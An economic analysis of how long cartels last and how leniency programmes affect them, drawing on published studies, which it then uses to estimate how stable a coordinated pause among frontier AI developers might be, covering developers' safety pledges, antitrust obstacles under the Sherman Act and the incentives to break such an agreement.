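Before then, even authorities hostile to cartels assumed they could do little about international ones, for diplomatic or legal reasons or for lack of evidence. The US Department of Justice had offered leniency since 1978, but on unclear terms, and it received about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity from fines and prison automatic for the first cartel member to come forward before an investigation began, and applications rose to about two a month.

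The lysine case followed in 1995. Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American food company Archer Daniels Midland, helped the FBI investigate his employer. The investigation broke up the cartel and led to the conviction of companies and senior managers.

The European Commission introduced leniency in July 1996 but kept discretion over how much to reduce fines. In February 2002 it guaranteed full immunity to the first firm to report a cartel before an investigation and opened this offer to ringleaders that had not coerced others. In 2008 it fined 34 firms a total of €2.27 billion in seven cartel cases.

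### The jump after 1995

Levenstein and Suslow compared cartels' risk of ending after 1995 with their risk in earlier years, allowing for differences in how cartels were organised. The hazard ratio was 4.36 for antitrust death (95 per cent interval: roughly 2 to 9) and 4.17 for natural death (roughly 1.7 to 10). The estimate for natural death is less robust. It falls to between 2.2 and 3.0 when the model includes members' financial condition, and to a statistically insignificant 2.06 in the 57 cartels with data on industry concentration.

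Of the 32 natural deaths, 17 were leniency applications. Automatic immunity made confessing much more attractive, so part of the rise in natural deaths comes directly from the change in policy.

Another part probably comes from how the sample was built. It contains no endings before 1990, which makes cartels seem less likely to end in the early years than they really were. It also leaves out cartels that were still running after 2007, so it overstates the chance of ending in the later years.

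A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 cartels are operating at the start of every year, each has a 12.5 per cent chance of ending that year, and new ones replace those that end. Suppose also that researchers identify every cartel that ended between 1990 and 2007 and trace each one back to its start.

| Period | Cartel-years in the sample | Endings | Apparent annual risk |
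|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 637 | 0 | 0% |
| 1990–95 | 522 | 75 | 14% |
| 1996–2007 | 641 | 150 | 23% |

The apparent risk is 6.5 per cent for all years before 1996 and 23 per cent afterwards, a ratio of 3.6, although the true risk never changed. Levenstein and Suslow's model compares cartels of the same age, but that would not remove the distortion, because it affects cartels of every age.

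The change in policy may still have had an effect, since leniency applications did surge and cartels were prosecuted. But the two hazard ratios cannot show how much a typical cartel's risk of ending rose, and we would expect them to be similar if much of the measured increase came from the sample.

Other things changed in the 1990s too. Chinese producers were taking over several vitamin markets in the years just before 1995, and each cartel the authorities exposed gave them leads to others. A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

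### Why firms confess

Leniency changes the choice between staying in a cartel and leaving it. In their American study, Levenstein and Suslow express this choice as an inequality, which in simplified form is

V − θΩ > D − L.

V is the present value of the member's future profits in the cartel. The authorities catch the cartel with probability θ, in which case the penalty is Ω. D is what the member would earn by breaking away, and L is what it would still have to pay after confessing, such as damages to customers. The member stays as long as the inequality holds.

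Suppose V is €100 million, Ω is €200 million, θ is 10 per cent, D is €60 million and L is €10 million. Staying is worth €80 million and confessing €50 million, so the member stays. Two different changes could lead it to confess:

- The chance of getting caught rises to 30 per cent. Staying is then worth only €40 million, although the cartel is as profitable as before.
- The cartel weakens and V falls to €65 million. Staying is then worth €45 million, although the authorities are no more likely to catch the cartel.

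Without leniency, the member in the second case would have stayed. Leaving would have been worth only €40 million, because the member would still have faced the €20 million expected penalty for its past conduct. Leniency can therefore end a cartel that is already in decline.

Shell's confession to its part in the wax cartel fits this account, and so does Rhône-Poulenc's choice to report the failing methionine cartel but not the profitable methylglucamine cartel. Rhône-Poulenc reported the methionine cartel to the European Commission in May 1999, six days after prosecutors charged Roche and BASF over vitamins. It later paid a fine for the methylglucamine cartel, in which the German drug company Merck received leniency.

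A member may also confess because it wants to expand in ways the agreement forbids. One firm in the laminated tube cartel applied for leniency because it wanted to enter the American market, which the agreement had closed to it.

Levenstein and Suslow cite work by the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo showing that leniency can make collusion easier to sustain when it only partly reduces fines. One reason is that members can threaten to report anyone who cheats on the cartel, and the reduction lowers the fine they would face if they did. Full immunity for only the first applicant is less likely to cause this problem, because it also rewards the cheating member for confessing first.

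### Why better enforcement can make caught cartels look older

Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang (2009) showed that even if an enforcement reform shortens cartels, the cartels caught can at first be older than those caught before it.

In one model, industries differ in how much a firm gains by cheating on its cartel. When the authorities become better at catching cartels, collusion stops being worthwhile in the industries where cheating is most tempting, and the cartels there collapse at once. The remaining cartels are more durable, so the average age at discovery rises. Later, the average falls because the authorities catch more of the durable cartels, which therefore end sooner.

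Suppose half of all caught cartels are fragile and last three years on average, while the other half are durable and last ten. The overall average is 6.5 years. Just after a reform, only durable cartels remain, so the average rises to ten. If the greater risk of discovery eventually cuts their average life to six years, the average ends up slightly lower than before the reform. If their average life falls only to eight years, the average stays higher than before the reform, even though durable cartels end sooner and fragile ones no longer form.

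The model therefore predicts that the average lifetime of caught cartels will rise and then fall, but not whether it will end up lower than it began. This makes it hard to judge a leniency programme by those lifetimes alone.

Some of the figures for the 81 international cartels fit the first half of the prediction. Cartels that ended with a leniency application lasted 10.3 years on average, compared with 8.1 for the whole sample. The average was also higher for cartels that ended after 1998. Levenstein and Suslow regard this as support for the model, but they did not test it formally.

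### The European evidence

Brenner (2009), in *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program*, treated the first three years after the 1996 reform as the short run and found no support for the predicted rise. De found that European cartels were more fragile when a leniency programme was in operation, but that the 2002 revision had no significant effect.

Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, argued that these studies mixed up short-run and long-run effects. Zhou instead sorted cartels by when they formed. Cartels that formed before a reform and ended after it should show the short-run effect, while those that formed after it should show the long-run effect. Using data on 126 European cartels that ended before April 2008, Zhou concluded that leniency improved both detection and deterrence.

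Among cartels formed before the 1996 reform, those that ended under each new programme had lasted longer than those that ended under the previous one, while cartels formed after a reform were short-lived. These lifetimes appear to match the prediction closely, but sorting cartels by when they formed and ended would produce a similar pattern even if leniency had no effect. A cartel that formed before July 1996 and ended after February 2002 must have lasted at least 67 months, and one that formed and ended between those dates cannot have lasted longer than that.

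The last column below gives the average lifetimes we would expect if cartels had always formed at a steady rate, faced a constant risk of ending, and lasted 95 months on average, as in Zhou's full sample.

| Formed | Ended | Cartels | Actual average (months) | Expected with no policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 1996 | Before July 1996 | 53 | 82 | 95 |
| Before July 1996 | July 1996–Feb 2002 | 36 | 101 | 125 |
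| Before July 1996 | After Feb 2002 | 17 | 190 | 194 |
| July 1996–Feb 2002 | July 1996–Feb 2002 | 4 | 27 | 20 |
| July 1996–Feb 2002 | After Feb 2002 | 11 | 47 | 62 |
| After Feb 2002 | After Feb 2002 | 5 | 31 | 22 |

The simple calculation produces the same pattern even with no change in policy. Zhou also used statistical models that control for economic conditions and other differences between cartels. But the short-run measure in those models still depends on which programme was in force when each cartel ended, and longer-lasting cartels are more likely to fall under a later programme. Only five European cartels in the data formed after the 2002 revision, too few to say much about its long-run effect. Zhou therefore added American cases, including 40 cartels that formed after the 1993 reform.

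Grouping all cartels by when they ended, regardless of when they formed, avoids most of this problem. Measured this way, the average lifetime rose from 82 months before the 1996 reform to 93 under the first programme and 118 after the 2002 revision. Harrington and Chang predicted a short-run rise, but lifetimes vary so much that a gap as large as that between the first and last periods would arise by chance about one time in ten. Confessions may also have helped the Commission prove earlier start dates, which would lengthen recorded lifetimes without changing the actual ones.

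Hellwig and Hüschelrath's averages also rise and then fall, as the model predicts, though unfinished investigations may explain the fall.

### American and worldwide evidence

In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller studied how many cartels were discovered, not how long they lasted. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also deters cartels, discoveries should then fall because there are fewer to find. Miller found this pattern in American cases from 1985 to 2005 and concluded that the 1993 leniency reform had improved both detection and deterrence.

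Levenstein and Suslow studied 247 American price-fixing cartels and found that cartels ended at almost the same rate after 1993 as before. The hazard ratio was 1.08, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.78 to 1.50. This interval rules out a fourfold increase in risk, like the one in their international study, but not a moderate increase.

They suggest that the authorities moved their resources from local cartels to international ones. If leniency made international cartels riskier while local ones received less attention, the two effects could cancel out in a sample that contains both kinds of cartel.

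The two conflicting effects in Harrington and Chang's model offer another explanation. Levenstein and Suslow used one measure for all years from 1993 onwards, so a temporary rise in the average age of caught cartels could hide a later fall. Miller's results are compatible with Levenstein and Suslow's because leniency can lead to more discoveries without lowering the average age of the cartels caught.

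Leniency may also work mainly by preventing cartels from forming. Levenstein and Suslow estimate that about 18 per cent fewer cartels formed per industry and year after 1993, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to a 4 per cent rise. The estimate uses only years in which an industry had at least one new cartel, so it misses any change in how often industries had none. It also counts only convicted cartels, and those formed recently have had less time to get caught, which would make formation appear to fall.

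In laboratory experiments, researchers can observe every cartel, including those that go undetected. Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, found that leniency deterred subjects from forming cartels but made the cartels that still formed more stable. If real firms react the same way, a leniency programme that deters cartels could leave their average duration unchanged or even lengthen it.

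Polemis found almost no link between leniency and duration in the worldwide OECD data, but this was a weak test. The proxy for leniency was a time trend that numbers the cases from 1 to 180, so it would also pick up anything else that changed across them. The trend also doesn't distinguish countries with a leniency programme from those without one, and many countries had one well before the database begins in 2012. It was statistically significant only among the shortest-lived fifth of cartels, where later cases had lasted slightly longer.

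Polemis also reports that fines shorten cartels, but only about eight of the 180 cartels were not fined. Authorities impose fines after a cartel ends, so a fine could have shortened a cartel's life only if its members expected it. In an ordinary regression on the same data, fined cartels lasted longer.

### When one investigation leads to others

Many firms belong to several cartels at once, so an investigation into one can expose the others. The 13 international cartels that authorities found through investigations of other cartels had lasted 8.8 years on average.

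Zhou (2016) studied European cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014 in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*. Of 176 leniency applications from cartels with overlapping membership, 44 per cent came within six months of a surprise inspection in another market where at least one member also colluded. Firms may have feared that investigators would look at their other products next, and may have wanted to confess while full immunity was still available.

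The European inspection and the confession might share a cause, such as an American investigation of the same companies. Zhou therefore excluded cartels with a member under American investigation, which reduced the sample from 127 cartels to 81. In the remaining cases, an inspection still led to more leniency applications in related markets. But the effect was small and sometimes statistically insignificant until Zhou controlled for firms' past infringements and experience of investigations, so its size is uncertain.

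An inspection did not significantly change the rate of leniency applications in the market under investigation, perhaps because it makes punishment more likely but also ends the chance of guaranteed immunity.

The United States uses a policy called Amnesty Plus to help an investigation in one market lead to cartels in others. A firm that is too late for immunity in one case can get a lighter penalty in that case by reporting another cartel. The European Union has no such rule, and Zhou argues from its experience that investigations can spread without one. However, the European Commission announces its inspections within days, which alerts firms in related markets, whereas the Department of Justice keeps its investigations confidential.

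The 2002 revision also seems to have led to more early confessions. Under the first European programme, the Commission received an application before it began investigating in 24 per cent of the cartels it detected, and the share nearly tripled after the revision. Allowing for other influences, Zhou estimates that the rate of applications before an investigation rose by about 77 per cent, while the rate during investigations did not change significantly. This is better evidence that automatic immunity helps the authorities find cartels than that it makes cartels end sooner.

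### Confessions to cartels that have already ended

Many firms apply for leniency only after an investigation has begun, although officials often describe it as a race to confess. Zhou found that this was true of 54 per cent of 338 European applications, and Leslie Marx and colleagues put the American figure at 80 to 90 per cent. Some of these applications came from firms seeking a reduced penalty after another cartel member had already confessed.

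The first leniency application often comes too late to have ended the cartel. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Delays in Leniency Application*, examined 96 European cartels, 78 of which had at least one leniency applicant. More than three-quarters of the first applications came after the cartel had ended, and nearly 40 per cent came at least a year afterwards. More than half came after a surprise inspection. Applications made after a cartel has ended may still help the authorities prove their case.

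After its cartel collapses, a firm can sensibly wait before applying for leniency, because it can still claim immunity as long as nobody else has confessed and the authorities have not opened an investigation. Confessing early would attract attention and might lead customers to claim damages. These delays conflict with Levenstein and Suslow's assumption that a firm applies for leniency when it leaves a cartel.

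Gärtner and Zhou contradict themselves on whether the 2002 revision shortened the delay between a cartel's end and the first leniency application. In their conclusion, they report both that they found support for shorter delays and that they did not. Their estimates imply that the revision roughly doubled the rate at which first applications arrived. The average delay fell from 20 months under the first programme to nine under the second, but some of that fall could again come from timing, since a cartel that ended shortly before the data stop cannot show a long delay.

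In 2022 the Department of Justice began requiring firms that want immunity to report promptly after discovering their involvement in a cartel. This gives firms less reason to wait, but it may expose defunct cartels sooner without shortening active ones.

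## What do these figures suggest about AI developers agreeing to hold back?

Most of the promises AI developers have made to hold back were each made by a firm acting alone. The cartel figures cover agreements among several firms, so they are no guide to most of the restraint that exists today.

### What developers have promised so far

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

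Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
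- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

Both promises cease to apply if even one competitor has a comparable model and weak safeguards. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 revision that it may still pause if it wants to. It did so in part in November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. This pause does not by itself stop Anthropic from training such models.

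Other developers also take account of what rivals do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the company's protocols for severe risks. Google has previously said that whether it adopts such protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

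On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, points out that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord is an agreement among rivals, but on oversight rather than holding back. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing, which is close to the opposite of a pause.

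The nearest thing to an agreement to slow down came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. But endorsing a slower pace falls short of agreeing how much to slow down, for how long and who checks. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles to going further.

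Levenstein and Suslow date the start of a cartel from the first known agreement between any two members. Four customers have asked a federal court in California to find that the AI developers made such an agreement that day.

### Is a joint pause a cartel?

Four customers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini are suing the companies behind them, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would give subscribers less value for their money. They object to rivals setting the pace among themselves, but accept that each company is free to slow down alone and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

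Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, similarly argues against an exemption because he thinks the companies could use it to collude and stifle competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

Supporters of coordination start from the same incentives but reach a different conclusion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. A price-fixing cartel has the same structure, but its customers lose when it holds. If an AI pause prevents a catastrophe, customers gain along with everyone else.

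In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) accepts much of both arguments. Felstead writes that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable thing the industry could do for safety, and that it is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering any justification. A pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could condemn it the same way.

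Even under the rule of reason, a safety defence might fail. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and triple damages.

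The legal risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the others are notified and pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme:

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
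| Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still holds back another's products |
| Developers sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court could condemn it without considering the reasons |

Arrangements such as firm commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause hold, but they would also prove in court that the developers had an agreement. Price-fixing cartels faced a similar trade-off with trade associations. Cartels that involved one were less likely to collapse on their own but more likely to be ended by antitrust action.

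### What government approval would change

Approval could take several forms, and the weaker ones would leave developers open to lawsuits. Felstead suggests that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidelines on when a pausing arrangement would be judged under the rule of reason. That would help, but a federal decision not to prosecute does not bind state attorneys general, and customers could still sue.

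Amodei has asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". This would let developers talk, but it might not cover a promise to stop. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. An American waiver would also not change European law, and Constantin notes that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

A statute would go furthest toward solving the antitrust problem. If Congress required developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, the problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors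 without human help.

Neither an exemption nor a statute looked close in the autumn of 2026. Hawley told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and Trump rejected the calls for regulation. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely.

### A starting estimate

The modern international cartels provide two starting rates for estimating how long an agreement to hold back might last if developers formed one. The cartels' annual risk of natural death was about 5 per cent, and their annual risk of ending from any cause was about 12 per cent. The table assumes that the risk stays constant.

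| Annual risk of ending | Survives two years | Survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (natural death only) | 90% | 77% |
| 12% (all causes) | 77% | 53% |
| 17% (natural death only, one member in financial distress) | 69% | 39% |
| 24% (all causes, one member in financial distress) | 58% | 25% |

The last two rows show how much a single adjustment can matter. Cartels with a member that could not cover its interest payments had 3.4 times the risk of natural death, which raises it from 5 per cent to 17. Adding the roughly 7 per cent risk of antitrust death, left unchanged, gives a total risk of 24 per cent.

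The adjustment is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.2 to 9.9, so the five-year figure of 39 per cent could be as high as 73 per cent or as low as 3 per cent. The 39 per cent also depends on the distress lasting all five years. If the member recovers after the first year, the figure is 68 per cent.

All of this is illustrative and applies only to agreements that have already formed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to pause their training runs for six months. The letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no lab paused. Cartel data include hardly any such failures to form an agreement.

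If developers had a 20 per cent chance of reaching an agreement, their chance of reaching one and keeping it for two years would be 18 per cent at the lower rate and 15 per cent at the higher one. The choice between the two rates would then matter much less than the chance of reaching an agreement, which the cartel studies do not estimate.

These figures don't show whether the 5 per cent or the 12 per cent rate better fits a lawful pause. Government approval would remove one danger, since more than half of the modern natural deaths were leniency applications, which members of a lawful agreement would have no reason to make. But legal cartels in Finland and legal American export associations still ended at about 12 per cent a year, although they had little to fear from prosecutors.

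### How AI developers differ from the cartels in the data

The number of members predicted little about how long real cartels lasted, so the small number of leading AI developers does not justify a lower estimate of the risk that an agreement between them would break down.

A cartel's market share was a better predictor, and a pact among the four biggest labs looks weak by that measure. In the essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs at or near the frontier in several countries. It also warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up.

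How long a pact would delay AI development depends on how far the outsiders are behind the leaders. Suppose the closest outsider is three months behind and the next is six.

If the leaders stopped completely and outsiders kept up their pace, the closest outsider would catch up in three months. If the leaders continued at half speed, the closest outsider would take six months and the next closest a year. In vitamin B6, by contrast, Chinese producers took about four years to win nearly half the market.

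These calculations may be too pessimistic. A gap measured on public models would leave out the newer ones that Anthropic is holding back. Outsiders who learn from the leaders' models would also slow down if the leaders did. Even an outsider that matched a leader's model might not win the leader's customers.

The starting rates probably understate the danger from outside competition, which ended only about 1 per cent of the modern cartels a year. If that risk were 30 per cent a year instead, the chance of lasting five years would fall from 77 to 13 per cent. The 30 per cent is invented, but a pact that left out developers three months behind its members could easily face a risk that large.

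AI developers also expect to grow fast. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, Basu reports. But growth had no consistent effect on how long real cartels lasted, so expected growth is no clear reason to raise or lower the estimate.

A pause would also tend to keep developers in their current ranking. A developer in fourth place that expects to catch up may resent this, much as Readymix, the member that brought down the German cement cartel, resented its fixed market share. Such a developer might join because it fears being left outside the agreement, then break it when an opportunity comes.

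Some developers also make heavy losses. OpenAI loses billions of dollars a year and would probably count as distressed by Levenstein and Suslow's measure, so the lower half of the table would apply. In theory, though, distress matters because a firm that may soon close has little reason to value the future. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, which does not suggest imminent closure. But investors are paying for expected progress, so a long pause could scare them off and cause the distress that would then end the pause.

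Outside assessors could help detect cheating on a pact. The White House accord calls for them, and Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, as Mowshowitz notes. An assessor with such access to several rivals would be a little like Fides, the Zurich trust company that collected sales figures for several cartels.

But to police a pause, assessors would have to spot a hidden training run quickly and tell the other developers, which is a different job from checking a company's safety measures. Felstead expects verification to be technically difficult. About four-fifths of the modern cartels monitored their members, so the starting rates already reflect fairly good monitoring. If developers could not verify one another's restraint, the risk would be higher than shown in the table.

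Developers would also find it hard to copy the compensation schemes of lasting cartels. A vitamin producer that sold too much could make up for it by buying from its rivals. A developer that has trained a model beyond the agreed limit cannot give back the progress it made, although it could delete the model or share it.

### When holding back costs money

The most important difference is that cartels raise their members' profits, while a pause in AI development may lower them. Firms don't form cartels they expect to lose money on, so no sample of cartels shows how long such an agreement would last.

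Suppose four developers each earn 10 a year while they race and 8 a year while they all pause. If one secretly breaks the pause, it earns 20 for a year before the others notice and they all go back to racing.

The threat of renewed competition stops members of a price-fixing cartel from cheating. It doesn't deter the four developers here, because each earns more from racing than from pausing. Each will therefore break the agreement if it cares only about money, however patient it is.

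Now suppose that each developer also values the harm it avoids in a year of pausing at v. It keeps the agreement when

(8 + v)/(1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 10δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (12 − v)/10.

The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that the developer that breaks the pause gains a lasting lead and earns 13 a year afterwards instead of 10.

| Value of the harm avoided (v) | Lowest δ if the lead lasts one year | Lowest δ if the lead is permanent |
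|---|---|---|
| 0 | never holds | never holds |
| 3 | 0.90 | never holds |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

Shared fear of harm can therefore replace profit as the reason to keep an agreement, but the fear has to be strong. It has to be stronger still if breaking the pause brings a lasting advantage, which is plausible for AI because a better model may help to build the next one.

Many people inside the companies seem to be afraid. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. But Axios reports that the signatories acknowledged that no lab could accept the consequences of slowing down alone.

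A company may also give the danger too little weight in its decisions. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, so a company that considers only its own losses will set v too low. Felstead adds that each lab may believe it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep going.

A pause might not cost developers money. They could save on training while still selling their existing models, at least until outsiders caught up. If pausing raised each developer's earnings to 14 in the example, the agreement would need a discount factor of only 0.60, even if nobody feared any harm. It would then be close to what the plaintiffs in California describe, and it would probably last longer than a pause that lost developers money. Trump, by contrast, argues that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies.

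Survival is also a less useful measure of success for a pause than for a price cartel. Members of many lasting cartels cheated now and then, and the others still earned most of the extra profit. A pause could also survive occasional cheating, but a single hidden training run might produce the model it was meant to prevent.

State enforcement could replace both profit and fear as reasons to keep the agreement. In the example, a developer that breaks the pause gains 12 in the first year, so an expected penalty above 12 would deter it if its lead lasted only a year. If the government had an even chance of catching the developer, the fine would have to exceed 24. If the lead were permanent, deterrence would require a larger fine or the power to make the developer give up the model.

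A government could also apply the rule to domestic developers that had refused to join a private pact, but foreign developers would not be bound unless other governments did the same. The restraint would then last as long as governments chose to enforce it, so the cartel figures, which come from agreements among private firms, would no longer be the right starting point for estimating its duration.
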